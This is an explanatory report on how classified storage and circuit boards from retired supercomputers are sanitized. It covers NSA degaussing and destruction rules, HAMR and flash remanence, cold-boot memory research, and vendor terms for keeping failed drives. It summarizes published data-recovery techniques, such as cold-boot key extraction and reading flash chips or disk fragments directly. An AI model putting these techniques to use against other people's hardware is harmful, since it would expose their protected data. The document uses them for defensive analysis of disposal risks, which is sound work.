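A degausser applies a magnetic field strong enough to reverse the magnetization of the grains on the platter. The field it needs depends on the coercivity of the platter's magnetic film, which is the opposing field strength that reduces the film's magnetization to zero. Engineers measure coercivity in oersteds and a degausser's field in gauss. In air, one oersted corresponds to one gauss, so staff can compare the two directly.

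According to manufacturer's figures in Recycling Today, one degausser on NSA's list produces a 20,000-gauss pulse and is rated for disks with coercivities of up to 5,000 oersteds and tapes of up to 2,800. The pulse is four times as strong as the highest-coercivity disk in that rating seems to require. Some margin is necessary because the field weakens with distance from the coil, the drive's metal parts can partly shield the platters, and some magnetic grains are harder to reverse than others.

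NSA's October 2025 list of approved degaussers gave separate oersted ratings for tapes and disks (NSA, 2025). Buyers had to check that a machine's model number matched the one in the list. A degausser can lose its approval, and NSA publishes a list of expired products, most recently in July 2026.

An earlier edition of the NSA's manual (NSA, 2014) defined degaussing as reducing a device's magnetization to zero. In 2026, the NSA defined it as using a magnetic field to change the polarity of the grains so that all boundaries between adjacent bits disappear. The newer wording better describes a degausser that uses a single strong pulse. The pulse can leave the grains magnetized in the same direction, so the platter is still magnetic but has no pattern to read.

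Degaussing also ruins the drive. Wei and colleagues explain that it removes the low-level formatting, which the drive needs to find its tracks, and damages the motor. Staff therefore can't check for leftover data by plugging the drive in. A weakened degausser might erase enough of the formatting to stop a drive from working but leave data that a laboratory could still read, and the drive would look the same from the outside as a properly erased one.

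NSA requires staff to test the degausser before each session. One of the two common designs, the permanent-magnet degausser, permanently loses strength if dropped or heated above 120 °F (48.9 °C). The other, the electronic pulse degausser, discharges stored electricity through a coil and weakens gradually with use. If a degausser fails the test, staff must contact the manufacturer and must not open the machine themselves.

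After degaussing the disk, staff must bend its internal platters. They may do this by any means or use a device from NSA's list, including any listed hard-drive shredder. In 2014, NSA only "highly recommended" bending the platters.

NSA does not explain why it made bending compulsory, but there are two likely reasons. Staff can easily tell a bent drive from one they have not processed yet, and bending obstructs the fastest way to read a platter outside its drive. An analyst can mount a flat platter on a spin-stand, a laboratory machine that rotates it under a separate head, and read a whole track in one turn. A warped platter would hit the head or swing too far away from it. SANS's *Spin Stand Microscopy of Hard Disk Data* describes how recovery from damaged drives has moved from optical and electron microscopes to magnetic force microscopy. This method doesn't need the platter to spin, but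 it is far slower than a spin-stand.

### Burning or grinding a disk

Staff may also incinerate the whole disk at more than 670 °C, without degaussing it first. The threshold is probably related to the melting point of aluminum, 660 °C, since many platters are made of it. Once a platter melts, the magnetic film on it can't keep its pattern. Under the 2014 manual, which gave no temperature for disks, staff were to burn them until the coating turned to ash or the heat deformed the platters.

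The other option is disintegration, in a machine that NSA has approved for hard disks. The 2026 manual does not give a particle size for disks and leaves that to the product lists. In 2014 NSA required particles with a nominal edge length of 2 mm. Disintegration doesn't change the magnetization of the pieces, so if staff don't degauss the disk, protection depends on how hard it is to read a fragment that small.

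A fragment can hold a lot of data. Wright, in *What happens when you overwrite data*, cites a paper from 2000 that asked whether manufacturers could ever reach 1 terabit per square inch, and disks with about that density are now on sale. A square inch is 645 mm² and a 2 mm square is 4 mm², so one surface of the fragment carries

(4 ÷ 645) × 10¹² bits ≈ 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.8 GB.

Most platters have data on both sides, which makes 1.6 GB per fragment, though error-correction data and positioning marks take up some of that. One side of a fragment would still hold nearly 40,000 times the 20 kB that DOE's 2004 rule for contaminated drives treated as negligible.

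The fragment can also contain unbroken stretches of data long enough to hold a short document. A density of 1 terabit per square inch could consist of 400,000 tracks per inch, with 2.5 million bits per inch along each track. In that case, about 31,000 tracks cross the fragment, and each leaves a 2 mm arc with about 25 kB on it. Many drives store data in 4 kB sectors, each with its own error correction, so an arc could contain about five complete sectors.

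The thesis *Data Reconstruction from a Hard Disk Drive using Magnetic Force Microscopy*, from the University of California, San Diego, examined whether someone could recover data from a modern, high-density disk by imaging its surface. The process cleaned up the microscope images and passed them through a simulated read channel, a model of the electronics that turn a head's signal into bits, to estimate the raw data on the disk. The test used a specially prepared drive, which is presumably easier to recover data from than an unfamiliar one.

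An analyst who recovered raw bits from a fragment would still have to undo the drive's encoding and error correction without the drive's own electronics. Forensics Wiki's *Recovering overwritten data* says that individual modern drives vary a lot because manufacturers exploit the variation to increase density. A recovery method that works on one drive may therefore fail on another of the same kind.

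Bit size, imaging time and the number of fragments also make recovery harder. At the density above, a bit is only about 10 nm long, which is probably close to the finest detail a magnetic force microscope can resolve. If each image covers a square 10 micrometers on a side and takes ten minutes, one surface of the fragment would require 40,000 images and about 280 days. A rich attacker could use several microscopes or scan only part of the fragment, but would first have to choose which fragment to scan. A platter from a standard 3.5-inch disk yields roughly 1,300 fragments, so Sequoia's 23,040 disks would have produced about 30 million even if each had only one platter. NSA also requires staff to mix the debris of many devices, which makes the search harder.

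I therefore don't expect anyone to recover a chosen file from 2 mm debris. A determined laboratory could still read a few sectors from a fragment, which might be enough to matter for nuclear weapon data. Degaussing the disk before grinding it removes this risk, and doing both meets NSA's rule without a separate bending step.

### Disks that degaussing does not fully erase

Some newer disks use heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Fitting more data on a platter requires smaller magnetic grains, but random thermal motion can flip the magnetization of very small grains. HAMR disks solve this problem with a film that has much higher coercivity. The write head is too weak to magnetize this film at room temperature, so a tiny laser first heats a spot to several hundred degrees. The heat briefly lowers the coercivity so the head can write the bit, and the spot retains the bit as it cools.

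A degausser that erases ordinary disks may leave a HAMR disk readable, because it acts on the platter when it is cold and its coercivity is highest. Heat works much better, because any magnetic material loses its magnetization above its Curie temperature. The laser in a HAMR drive heats the film close to this temperature during writing.

NSA approves only incineration above 670 °C for HAMR disks "at this time". Its manual also refers readers to the product lists for additional methods, so a laboratory without a suitable furnace should check the current list of disk-destruction devices. The degausser list does not cover HAMR disks, because NSA restricted it to conventional magnetic disks in 2025.

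Staff have to recognize a HAMR disk before they can treat it correctly. NSA warns that any hard drive made after 2020 may be one. HAMR drives sold in the United States must carry a label stating compliance with laser safety rules, and those sold in the European Union must carry the words "Class 1 consumer laser product EN 50689:2021". If a technician misses the label and degausses and bends the disk, it will look properly sanitized, but the data may still be on the platters.

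Hybrid drives cause a similar problem. They contain magnetic platters and some flash memory, usually as a cache for frequently used data. Degaussing erases the platters but leaves the flash intact. NSA gives staff three options: grind up the whole drive in an approved machine, burn it at more than 670 °C, or take it apart. Staff who take the drive apart separate the external circuit board from the metal case, degauss and bend the case as they would an ordinary disk, and destroy the board as they would a flash device.

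According to NSA, laptop disks made after 2005 and enterprise disks made after 2012 may be hybrids. Sequoia's original disks, in place by spring 2012, were probably too old to be hybrids, but the replacements that Livermore installed over the next eight years could have been. A laboratory can't assume that all the drives in a rack are the same type just because they fit the same slots. NSA adds that some hard disks and solid-state drives look identical at first glance, and tells staff to identify them by manufacturer and model number.

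### Magnetic tape

Tape stores data magnetically, as a disk does, but in particles on a long plastic ribbon. It's easier to erase because its coercivity is usually lower. The degausser rated for 5,000-oersted disks was rated for tapes only up to 2,800 oersteds. A degausser approved only for tape may therefore be too weak for a disk.

NSA allows staff to degauss tapes, grind them into particles of nominally 2 mm, or burn them at more than 650 °C. As with disks, they have to test the degausser before using it. Tapes don't need a further step like bending a disk's platters, so a degaussed tape can go on to administrative declassification in one piece.

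The 2 mm limit is more comfortable for tape than for disks because a cartridge spreads its data over a much larger area. At full capacity, Livermore's tape library holds about 15 TB per cartridge. A half-inch tape one kilometer long has an area of about 12.7 million mm², so a 2 mm square of it would hold

15 TB × 4 ÷ 12,700,000 ≈ 5 MB.

That is less than a hundredth of what one surface of the disk fragment holds. It's still enough for a long report.

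### Flash storage

Flash memory is harder to erase with software than a hard disk. A flash chip groups its charge-storing cells into pages and the pages into blocks. In the chips that Wei and colleagues studied, a block typically had 64 to 256 pages. The drive can write a single page, but writing can only turn 1s into 0s. To turn 0s back into 1s, the drive has to erase the whole block.

When a computer overwrites a sector on a flash drive, the drive's flash translation layer (the software that tracks where data is stored) therefore writes the new version to an empty page and updates its map. The old version stays in its page until the drive erases the block containing it. The computer can no longer read the old version because the map doesn't lead there, but someone who removes the chip can. The drives in the study also had 6 to 25 percent more flash than their advertised capacity. They use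 this spare space to manage their blocks, and a program that overwrites every address available to the computer may not reach all of it.

Wei and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure. They filled each drive with a recognizable 88-byte pattern, repeated five times in every sector and numbered so that they could identify each copy. They then applied an erasure method, took the drive apart and read its chips directly with a reader they had built for $1,000. They estimated that a simpler reader would cost as little as $200 and need only moderate skill to build. In one demonstration, they put 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them.

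The built-in erase commands did not always work, although they should have been the most reliable method because the manufacturer knows where the drive keeps its data. Of twelve drives, eight reported that they supported the standard security commands. Four of these erased reliably. Another encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell whether its erase had worked. Two had a bug that could stop the command from working, though they correctly reported the failure. The last drive reported success but left all its data in place, and a computer could still open the file system.

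Overwriting the whole drive usually worked after two passes, but one drive still held about 1 GB, or 1 percent, of the original data after twenty passes. Another still held a single copy of the test pattern after a commercial program ran a four-pass Defense Department procedure. On some drives, a single pass in random order would have taken 58 to 140 hours.

Attempts to erase a single file were much less successful. None of the overwriting protocols the researchers tried was reliable. In the worst cases, about three quarters of a file survived on a solid-state drive and 85 percent on a USB stick. Overwriting the free space 100 times left 79 to 87 percent of the deleted data on one drive.

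They also put seven flash chips through a degausser that NSA had evaluated, with a rotating field of 14,000 gauss and a second field of 8,000 gauss at right angles to the chips. They thought the field might induce currents strong enough to damage the chips' wiring, but all the data survived.

The study is old and covers few drives, so its failure rates are a poor guide to a drive bought today. None of the twelve supported the newer "block erase" command, then still a draft standard, which tells a drive to erase every block that has held user data, including those the user can't reach. Current drives may well do better, but Wei and colleagues concluded that each implementation needs its own test before anyone can trust it, and their test destroyed the drive. A laboratory could test a few samples of a model, but an update to the drive's software might change the result.

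NSA avoids the question by requiring physical destruction. Staff must grind flash devices in a machine approved for that type of device, or burn them at more than 500 °C. The 2026 manual again leaves the particle size to the product list. The April 2016 list required machines to reduce a memory chip to pieces of "four millimeters square or less" (NSA, 2016). This seems to mean an area of 4 mm², since that matches the 2 mm edge in the 2014 manual.

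A 4 mm² piece of a flash chip can hold more data than the same area of a disk. If a chip stored 10 gigabits per square millimeter, each piece would hold 5 GB. However, the $1,000 reader worked through the chip's pins, and a small piece of silicon has lost most of the wiring that leads to them. An attacker would have to find and connect to the severed wires, or measure the charge in the cells directly. The main danger is that a chip gets through the machine whole. This is more likely in a machine approved only for hard disks, because a memory chip can be much smaller than a platter.

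### How the rules changed between 2014 and 2026

| Medium | NSA, 2014 | NSA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional hard disk | Degauss (bending recommended), grind to 2 mm, or burn | Degauss and bend, grind in an approved machine, or burn above 670 °C |
| HAMR disk | No separate rule | Burn above 670 °C |
| Hybrid drive | No separate rule | Grind, burn above 670 °C, or treat disk and circuit board separately |
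| Tape | Degauss or burn to ash | Degauss, grind to 2 mm, or burn above 650 °C |
| Flash | Grind to 2 mm or burn to ash | Grind in an approved machine or burn above 500 °C |

NSA's 2026 manual has stricter rules for disks than the 2014 manual and adds an option for tape. In 2014 NSA also let staff take a disk apart and erase the platters with a hand-held degaussing wand, a method the 2026 manual doesn't mention. Because the 2014 manual treated all hard disks alike, a laboratory that still followed it could degauss a HAMR disk without bending the platters and release the disk with its data intact.

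## Memory chips, processors and circuit boards

After staff remove a supercomputer's drives, thousands of circuit boards remain. Nearly all the memory on those boards is volatile, but a few small chips keep their contents without power, and someone has to decide how those chips affect the handling of the rest of the board.

### Why DRAM and SRAM forget

As charge leaks out of a DRAM cell's capacitor, the cell drifts toward a resting value, which is 0 in some cells and 1 in others, depending on the wiring. The computer normally refreshes each cell every 32 or 64 milliseconds. That interval has to be short enough for the leakiest cells, but most can hold their data for much longer, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023).

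An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, and its core is a pair of circuits that hold each other in one of two states. It needs no refreshing while it has power. Processors use SRAM for their caches, the small, fast memories that hold data they are about to use. SRAM also keeps its data briefly after losing power, and for longer when it is cold. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues found that it kept almost 100 percent of its data for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C.

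### The cold-boot experiments

Security engineers used to assume that DRAM was empty almost as soon as a computer lost power. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested this in *Lest We Remember* (2008), using six computers dating from 1999 to 2007. They filled part of the memory with a pseudorandom pattern, let it decay for a set time and counted how many bits were wrong. In completely decayed memory, about 50 percent of the bits are wrong, because the rest still match by chance.

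At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the machine whose memory faded fastest lost all its data in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took an average of 35 seconds. Some traces lasted longer. After a minute, the memory in the 1999 machine had an error rate of 41 percent, which is high but not quite random.

Cooling the chips made them keep their data much longer without power. The researchers sprayed them with upside-down cans of compressed-air duster, which brought them to about −50 °C. The 1999 machine then had no errors after a minute, and every module they cooled would have kept at least 99.9 percent of its bits for that long. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, one module had errors in only 0.17 percent of the bits they checked.

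An attacker can steal the key to an encrypted disk by cooling the memory of a running computer, moving the modules to a second computer and reading them there. The copy doesn't have to be perfect, because encryption software often keeps values derived from the key in memory to save time. Halderman and colleagues used these values to correct errors. With 10 percent of the bits decayed, they could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, within seconds. By contrast, 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) includes an English sentence that is almost unreadable with 10 percent of its bits changed.

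Newer memory loses data faster when warm, but not fast enough to stop cold boot attacks. In 2017, Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues tested five DDR3 modules and two newer DDR4 modules (*Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*). At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant fraction of their data within 3 seconds. At about −25 °C, they kept 90 to 99 percent during the roughly 5 seconds it took to move them to another machine. The processors in the DDR4 machines also scrambled data before writing it to memory, but the researchers worked out the scrambling keys from the memory.

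3mdeb, a firmware company, tested twelve DDR4 and DDR5 modules at about 18 to 19 °C. Most had no useful data left after about 3 seconds, and the desktop DDR5 modules lost everything immediately. But in one 4 GB DDR4 module, only 6 percent of the bits had changed after 20 seconds, and full decay took two minutes. An 8 GB module from the same product family lost its data almost immediately. The company ran each series only once, so the exact times are uncertain, but the outlier is a good reason not to rely on an average. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends, as a general rule, waiting two minutes before leaving a computer unattended.

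Supercomputers generally use error-correcting memory, which 3mdeb could not test because the firmware overwrites it at start-up. Halderman and colleagues pointed out that a thief could still read a module by moving it to a computer that skips this step, and that the error correction might even help the thief.

### NSA's 60-minute rule

NSA's 60-minute rule covers DRAM, SRAM and volatile field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), and the hour starts only when all power is gone. After unplugging the equipment, NSA staff hold down the power button to drain the capacitors before taking the equipment apart.

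An hour is 30 times as long as 3mdeb's slowest module needed. The rule sets no temperature, but it leaves room for a cold warehouse. As a rough rule of thumb, DRAM holds its data twice as long for every 10 °C drop in temperature. If so, that module, which took 120 seconds at 19 °C, would take

120 s × 2⁴ = 1,920 s, or 32 minutes,

at −21 °C. Someone with liquid nitrogen could outlast the hour, but they would have to reach the memory within seconds of the shutdown, inside a guarded building.

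A more likely mistake is to start timing the power-off period too early. A server that is off but still plugged in usually keeps supplying power to its management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators restart and monitor the server remotely. Many boards also have a coin battery that can last for years and preserves a little SRAM for the clock and start-up settings.

The rule does not cover non-volatile RAM. Magneto-resistive RAM stores data in the direction of magnetization, ferroelectric RAM in the polarization of a crystal, and resistive RAM in the electrical resistance of a thin film. NSA requires staff to destroy these chips the same way they destroy flash memory. Yitbarek and colleagues warned in 2017 that non-volatile modules would soon be made to fit ordinary DDR4 slots. A technician who assumes that everything in a memory slot is DRAM could therefore release a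 module with all its data still on it.

### What else is on the board

On a typical server board, one flash chip holds the firmware that the main processor runs to start the machine, and another holds the management controller's firmware. Volatile FPGAs often load their configuration from a separate flash chip, so cutting the power erases the configuration from the FPGA but not from the flash chip. Voltage regulators can store settings, and memory modules carry a small chip that identifies them to the computer.

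A manufacturer's statement of volatility is supposed to make these parts easy to find. BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product* gives the size, location and function of each of these parts on a server board, and a way to clear it. The parts include 128 bytes of clock and settings memory, a 64 MB chip for the main firmware and another 64 MB chip for the management controller. BCM answers "No" for all three under "User Data".

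That answer describes the chips' purpose but doesn't prove that nobody could store other data on them. Dell EMC's *Statement of Volatility* (2017), the form for one of Dell's servers, includes the more useful question of whether user programs or the operating system can write to the part during normal operation. A chip that accepts firmware updates can often accept other data from someone with enough access. A 64 MB chip can hold 3,200 times as much data as DOE's old 20 kB limit for contaminated drives.

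These statements can also be wrong. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility* (2023) lists a server's processor as non-volatile, but the clearing procedure it gives, removing the mains power and battery for five minutes, works only on volatile memory. NSA's advice on these statements includes the words "if available", and a laboratory may struggle to get one for a ten-year-old custom board.

The manufacturer's erase procedure may not remove all traces of data from flash memory. Skorobogatov explains in *Data remanence in non-volatile semiconductor memory (Part I)* that some charge remains in a flash cell after each erasure. This charge slightly changes the voltage at which the cell's transistor switches on, which can reveal the earlier value. NSA's rules for flash drives also apply to flash chips on a circuit board.

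### An accelerator board

Supercomputers and AI data centers both use accelerators, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* describes a board with eight graphics processors (GPUs), each with 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory. High-bandwidth memory is DRAM, so the 60-minute rule applies to all 640 GB. The rule also applies to the SRAM caches inside the processors.

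| Part of an accelerator server | Keeps data without power? | What it normally holds |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | No | Users' data, including model weights |
| Caches and registers | No | Data in use at that moment |
| GPU firmware and settings chips | Yes | Firmware, serial numbers, records of memory faults |
| Voltage regulators | Yes, in many designs | Electrical settings |
| Management controller's flash | Yes | Firmware, accounts, network settings, logs |

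The management controller is the persistent part most likely to hold sensitive information. It may sit on a different board from the accelerators, so staff have to check the whole server. NVIDIA's *Security* guide for its DGX H100 and H200 servers recommends connecting the controller's network port to a separate management network behind a firewall. A controller can store user names and passwords, and some also record the server's console output. If a program prints a classified value to the console, it may end up in flash. Fault records are less of a concern because they normally give the location of a bad memory cell rather than the data in it.

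NVIDIA's documents are not entirely consistent about volatile memory. For Jetson Thor, a smaller AI module, NVIDIA gives "Power off" as the way to clear its 128 GB of DRAM. Yet NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) lets owners of some DGX servers keep faulty components because sensitive data might remain in "system memory". NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* had used nearly the same phrase for an older server. The wording is probably loose, since the service also covers solid-state drives, and it is weak evidence that GPU memory keeps data without power.

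### Why shred a board that has forgotten its data?

The boards of the Los Alamos supercomputer Roadrunner and of Sierra, Sequoia's successor at Livermore, were shredded, although NSA doesn't require this for boards that carry only volatile memory. Its manual gives no reason for shredding whole boards.

The best-documented reason for shredding is uncertainty about the components. NSA anticipates that staff may be unable to identify the memory in a device, and the Supermicro statement shows that asking the manufacturer may not resolve the uncertainty. Under NSA's procedure for hybrid drives, staff also don't have to identify which chips hold data before destroying the circuit board. For laser printers, however, staff may remove and destroy the non-volatile memory, then clean or burn the few other parts that can retain an image. The manual therefore supports shredding as a precaution, but it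 also shows that a laboratory could remove the risky chips and keep the rest.

Removing them takes time, and a supercomputer has a great many boards. Suppose a technician needed five minutes to find and remove the persistent chips from each of Sequoia's 98,304 compute cards. The job would take

98,304 × 5 ÷ 60 = 8,192 hours,

or about four years of full-time work. The technician would also have to get every card right, whereas a shredder treats a board with an unexpected flash chip like any other. This is a strong practical argument, but it rests on arithmetic and an assumed five minutes. NSA's manual doesn't discuss the cost of inspection.

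A third possible reason is that memory which has held the same data for a long time may retain a physical trace of it. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) describes two ways this can happen. Fast-moving electrons can lodge in a transistor's insulation and change the voltage at which it switches. Strong currents can also push metal atoms along a wire, gradually changing its resistance. Unlike the leftover charge in a cold-boot attack, these changes can survive after the cell has lost its data.

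Gutmann cites a 1980s case in which SRAM in a bank security device had stored the same encryption keys for so long that they reappeared almost intact when someone switched the device on. In later tests, SRAM showed measurable changes after 100 to 500 seconds of stress. Cell read times returned to normal after about an hour and a half at 75 °C, three days at 50 °C or nearly two months at 20 °C.

The evidence that a supercomputer's chips retain recoverable data is weak. Gutmann wrote that general-purpose processors handle such varied data that none of it has much effect on the circuitry. The DRAM tests he cited found changes in circuits that many cells share, but did not examine individual cells. An accelerator that runs one AI model for months is more of a concern, because the same weights may stay at the same addresses throughout. Even so, an attacker would have to measure tiny differences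 among the 640 billion cells in a single GPU's memory, and Gutmann's paper does not show that anyone could do this.

NSA's own manual is also evidence that imprinting is not the reason laboratories shred their boards, because it does not require NSA staff to address imprinting in memory chips. It mentions burn-in only for displays and treats DRAM and SRAM as sanitized after an hour without power, although the changes Gutmann describes could last for weeks at room temperature.

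## Keeping failed drives instead of returning them to the vendor

Drives fail throughout a supercomputer's life, so a laboratory has to start destroying classified disks years before it retires the machine. A commercial customer would normally return a failed drive to the vendor for a replacement, but the weapons laboratories have to keep and destroy any drive that has held classified data, and someone has to pay for the new one.

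### The warranty exchange

Support contracts usually treat a repair as a swap. Under Hewlett Packard Enterprise's standard terms, a customer who keeps a failed part has to buy the replacement, according to the company's 2025 sales brief *HPE Defective Media Solutions*. Getting the part back lets the vendor confirm the failure, look for the cause, and perhaps repair and reuse the part. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5 System* (2024) lets the vendor replace a failed component with a remanufactured one, provided the vendor has fully tested it. Remanufactured parts presumably come from returned ones, so a drive that one customer sends back could end up with another.

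Returning a failed drive to the vendor is risky because the drive may still hold all its data. A hard disk that no longer responds may have a burnt-out circuit board or a seized motor but undamaged platters. Staff can't overwrite such a disk or check its contents, but a data recovery firm can fit a working board or move the platters to another drive. If a solid-state drive's controller fails, someone can still remove the flash chips and read them directly, as Wei and colleagues did.

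Other drives still work when staff remove them. StorageNewsletter (2016) describes a Livermore file system with diagnostic software meant to catch problems before they affect the data. If staff replace a disk after an early warning, anyone who plugs it in may be able to read nearly all of its data.

DOE's rules left little room for returns anyway, since its 2008 manual barred staff from releasing a classified drive even after purging it.

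### What the laboratories ask of vendors

The clearest public terms for keeping failed drives come from Commodity Technology Systems 2 (CTS-2), a joint purchase of mid-sized clusters for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026) reported that one of these clusters, Lynx, went into production at Livermore in June 2026 for work that includes nuclear weapons simulations.

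The draft statement of work for CTS-2 made one exception to the usual exchange: "failed FRUs or nodes (except for nonvolatile media) will be returned". An FRU, or field-replaceable unit, is any part that a technician can swap on site. The line is preserved in the questions and answers accompanying Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020) because a bidder asked what it meant.

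Livermore defined non-volatile media as media that can store user or system information, including passwords and configuration data. They include hard disks and solid-state drives, and potentially motherboards, network cards, RAID controllers and management controllers. Volatile memory modules are "not an issue". The laboratories need a statement of volatility before they may return any failed part with non-volatile media.

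The laboratories can still return a part with non-volatile memory to the vendor if the vendor supplies steps for clearing it and the laboratories' security staff approve those steps. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that the laboratories prefer to return as many parts as their security procedures allow, and had done so successfully. Each site controls its own security plan, but for these purchases the three laboratories work with the vendor to get statements that all three accept.

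Money is probably the reason failed boards can be returned, while Roadrunner's and Sierra's boards were shredded at retirement. The laboratory gets a working board in exchange for a failed one if security staff approve the return, but the boards of an obsolete machine are worth little. It's also easier to check one type of board against its paperwork when the vendor still makes it.

A laboratory can keep a drive and return the rest of the computer only if the drive can be removed. The U.S. Department of Energy (2018) warned its sites about computers with drives soldered to the logic board, and advised sites that already owned some to develop procedures for handling the board and drive together.

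The CTS-2 terms were a draft, and Livermore planned to negotiate the final version with the winning bidder. The final contract may therefore differ.

The ATS-5 document covers a much larger machine, which Los Alamos planned to install in 2027. It requires the vendor to repair or replace any failing hardware it supplied, at its own expense. But neither the maintenance section nor the outline of the maintenance plan specifies who keeps a failed drive. Storage media come up only under deinstallation, where bidders offer an option to remove the machine at the end of its life. The vendor would then have to destroy the media to the satisfaction of the laboratory's operator, return them at the operator's request, or both. All the ATS-5 requirements are targets for negotiation, so the eventual contract could still include a term on failed drives.

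No public clause on failed drives turned up for Sequoia, Sierra or El Capitan, although their contracts may well have one.

### Spare parts and repair staff

A vendor can't always send a technician to a classified machine at short notice. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) requires subcontractors to give at least three business days' notice before a scheduled entry into a limited area, a type of security zone. To enter without an escort, the technician needs a personal clearance and the company needs a facility clearance, which depends partly on who owns and controls the company. The laboratory's *MPO Work on LLNS Controlled Premises* (2024) allows uncleared contractor staff to work in these areas only under escort.

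The two purchases set different clearance requirements for vendor staff. For CTS-2, Livermore told bidders that repair staff would need only the standard badge for uncleared people, and that it did not anticipate requiring either a DOE L clearance or the higher Q clearance. An uncleared technician working on a classified cluster would need an escort, who would have to make sure the failed drive stayed behind. Los Alamos plans to put ATS-5 in an area that requires a Q clearance. The vendor must get clearances for its on-site support staff and pay for escorts if uncleared US citizens help install the machine.

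Los Alamos asked bidders to price two levels of support for ATS-5. Under one, the vendor's technicians respond around the clock and reach the machine within four hours. Under the other, they are available nine hours a day, five days a week, and the vendor trains laboratory staff to do repairs outside those hours.

On-site spares allow fast repairs under either arrangement. The vendor of a CTS-2 cluster must keep enough parts at the laboratory to maintain full operation for at least a week, and the ATS-5 vendor must keep enough for two weeks of normal repairs. Los Alamos also wants spare nodes equal to at least 1 percent of the machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) told CTS-2 bidders it would judge their estimates of each part's mean time between failures, and how those estimates related to the proposed stock of spares.

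### What happens to one failed drive

The contracts and federal rules imply roughly the following sequence when a disk in a classified file system starts to report read errors. The logging and storage steps are inferences from general rules for classified material, because the laboratories' own procedures do not seem to be public.

1. An administrator takes the disk out of service, and its RAID group keeps working without it.
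2. A cleared or escorted technician pulls the disk from its enclosure and installs one from the on-site spares. The software rebuilds the missing data on the new disk.
3. Staff record the failed disk's model, serial number, former slot and classification level, together with the date and the name of the person who removed it. They also give the vendor enough information to replace the spare. Hewlett Packard Enterprise requires customers who keep a drive to copy the details from its label and send them to the company.
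4. Staff label the disk as classified if it isn't already labeled, and lock it in storage approved for the highest level of data it ever held.
5. Staff destroy the disk by a method that suits its type and record the destruction against its serial number.
6. The vendor sends a new disk to refill the spares.

A technician might want to try the failed disk in another machine first, to see whether the fault was temporary. Los Alamos does not want the ATS-5 vendor to do this in the main system, but may agree to it in a test system. The test system has to be approved for the data on the disk, and the disk may spend several days there instead of in a safe.

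The fourth step can last much longer than the others. A laboratory that follows NSA's advice to sanitize devices in bulk has to let failed disks accumulate. A disk waiting for the next batch is easier to steal than one bolted into a rack, and no computer will report an error if it goes missing. A laboratory with its own degausser could erase each disk on the day of removal and leave only the grinding for later, though degaussing would not work on flash drives or on disks with heat-assisted recording.

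Environmental rules can also delay disposal. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe separate waste categories for hazardous and non-hazardous classified drives. When its staff made the slides, Sandia had not yet tested solid-state drives for hazardous materials, so it had to manage them all as hazardous waste.

### How many drives fail in service

For comparison, the best recent count of drives destroyed at retirement comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a DOE science laboratory in Tennessee. In 2024 it retired Alpine, the file system of its Summit supercomputer, and shredded the drives even though the data were unclassified (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System*, 2024). DatacenterDynamics' *ORNL shreds 32,000 disk drives from Summit supercomputer* gives the exact number as 32,494.

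If a file system has N drives, a fraction r of them fails each year, and staff replace each one, the number of failures over t years is about

N × r × t.

A drive's failure rate depends on its model, age and temperature. All three rows below assume seven years of service and an annual failure rate of 1 or 2 percent, which is plausible for enterprise disks but was not measured on any of these systems.

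| File system | Drives installed | Failures at 1 percent a year | Failures at 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore file system of 2016 | 2,880 | 202 | 403 |
| Sequoia | 23,040 | 1,613 | 3,226 |
| Alpine | 32,494 | 2,275 | 4,549 |

(StorageNewsletter describes the 2016 system as six units, apparently with 480 drives in each, which makes 2,880.)

In each case, the failed drives amount to 7 or 14 percent of the number left at retirement, because the ratio is r × t. A failed drive would be much easier to lose track of than one removed at retirement. Tom's Hardware's *ORNL shreds 250 petabytes of disk drives from the Summit supercomputer* mentions an earlier Oak Ridge job in which staff took nine months to dismantle a system of 20,000 drives. That was a planned project with assigned staff, and it handled about 500 drives a week. A system of Alpine's size would lose only 6 to 12 drives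 a week to failure, and different technicians might remove them over several years.

If staff destroyed these drives every three months, 80 to 160 would accumulate in storage between rounds. DatacenterDynamics, citing Tom's Hardware, reports that Alpine's drives hold 10 TB each, so a full batch could hold about 0.8 to 1.6 PB, roughly as much as Sequoia's entire memory.

The same arithmetic gives the size of the spares pool. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, a system like Alpine would need an average of 12 or 13 new drives every two weeks. The pool has to be larger than that because failures aren't evenly spaced. If failures are independent, a pool of 20 would fall short in just under 2 percent of two-week periods.

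Drives from one production batch may share a defect and fail together. For ATS-5, Los Alamos wants the right to demand early replacement of components when the pattern of failures suggests more will fail. Early replacement is sensible for reliability, but it could add hundreds of working, readable drives to the disposal queue at once.

### Who pays for the drives that stay

Vendors sell the right to keep failed parts as an add-on to support contracts. With Hewlett Packard Enterprise's basic option, customers keep failed disks and still get replacements. A broader option also covers memory, network cards, controllers, processors and system boards. Neither option lets new customers keep failed graphics processors, which matters for AI clusters. Before a part is replaced, customers have to tell the support agent that they want to keep it. They are responsible for destroying it or permanently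 taking it out of use.

The option has existed since at least 2017. InstantMarkets' *NetApp Enterprise Storage Lease and associated warranty* reproduces a parts list from that year with "Non-Returnable Disk Plus" on a separate line from support for the same equipment. NetApp also made Sequoia's disk enclosures, but the list does not show whether Livermore bought the option.

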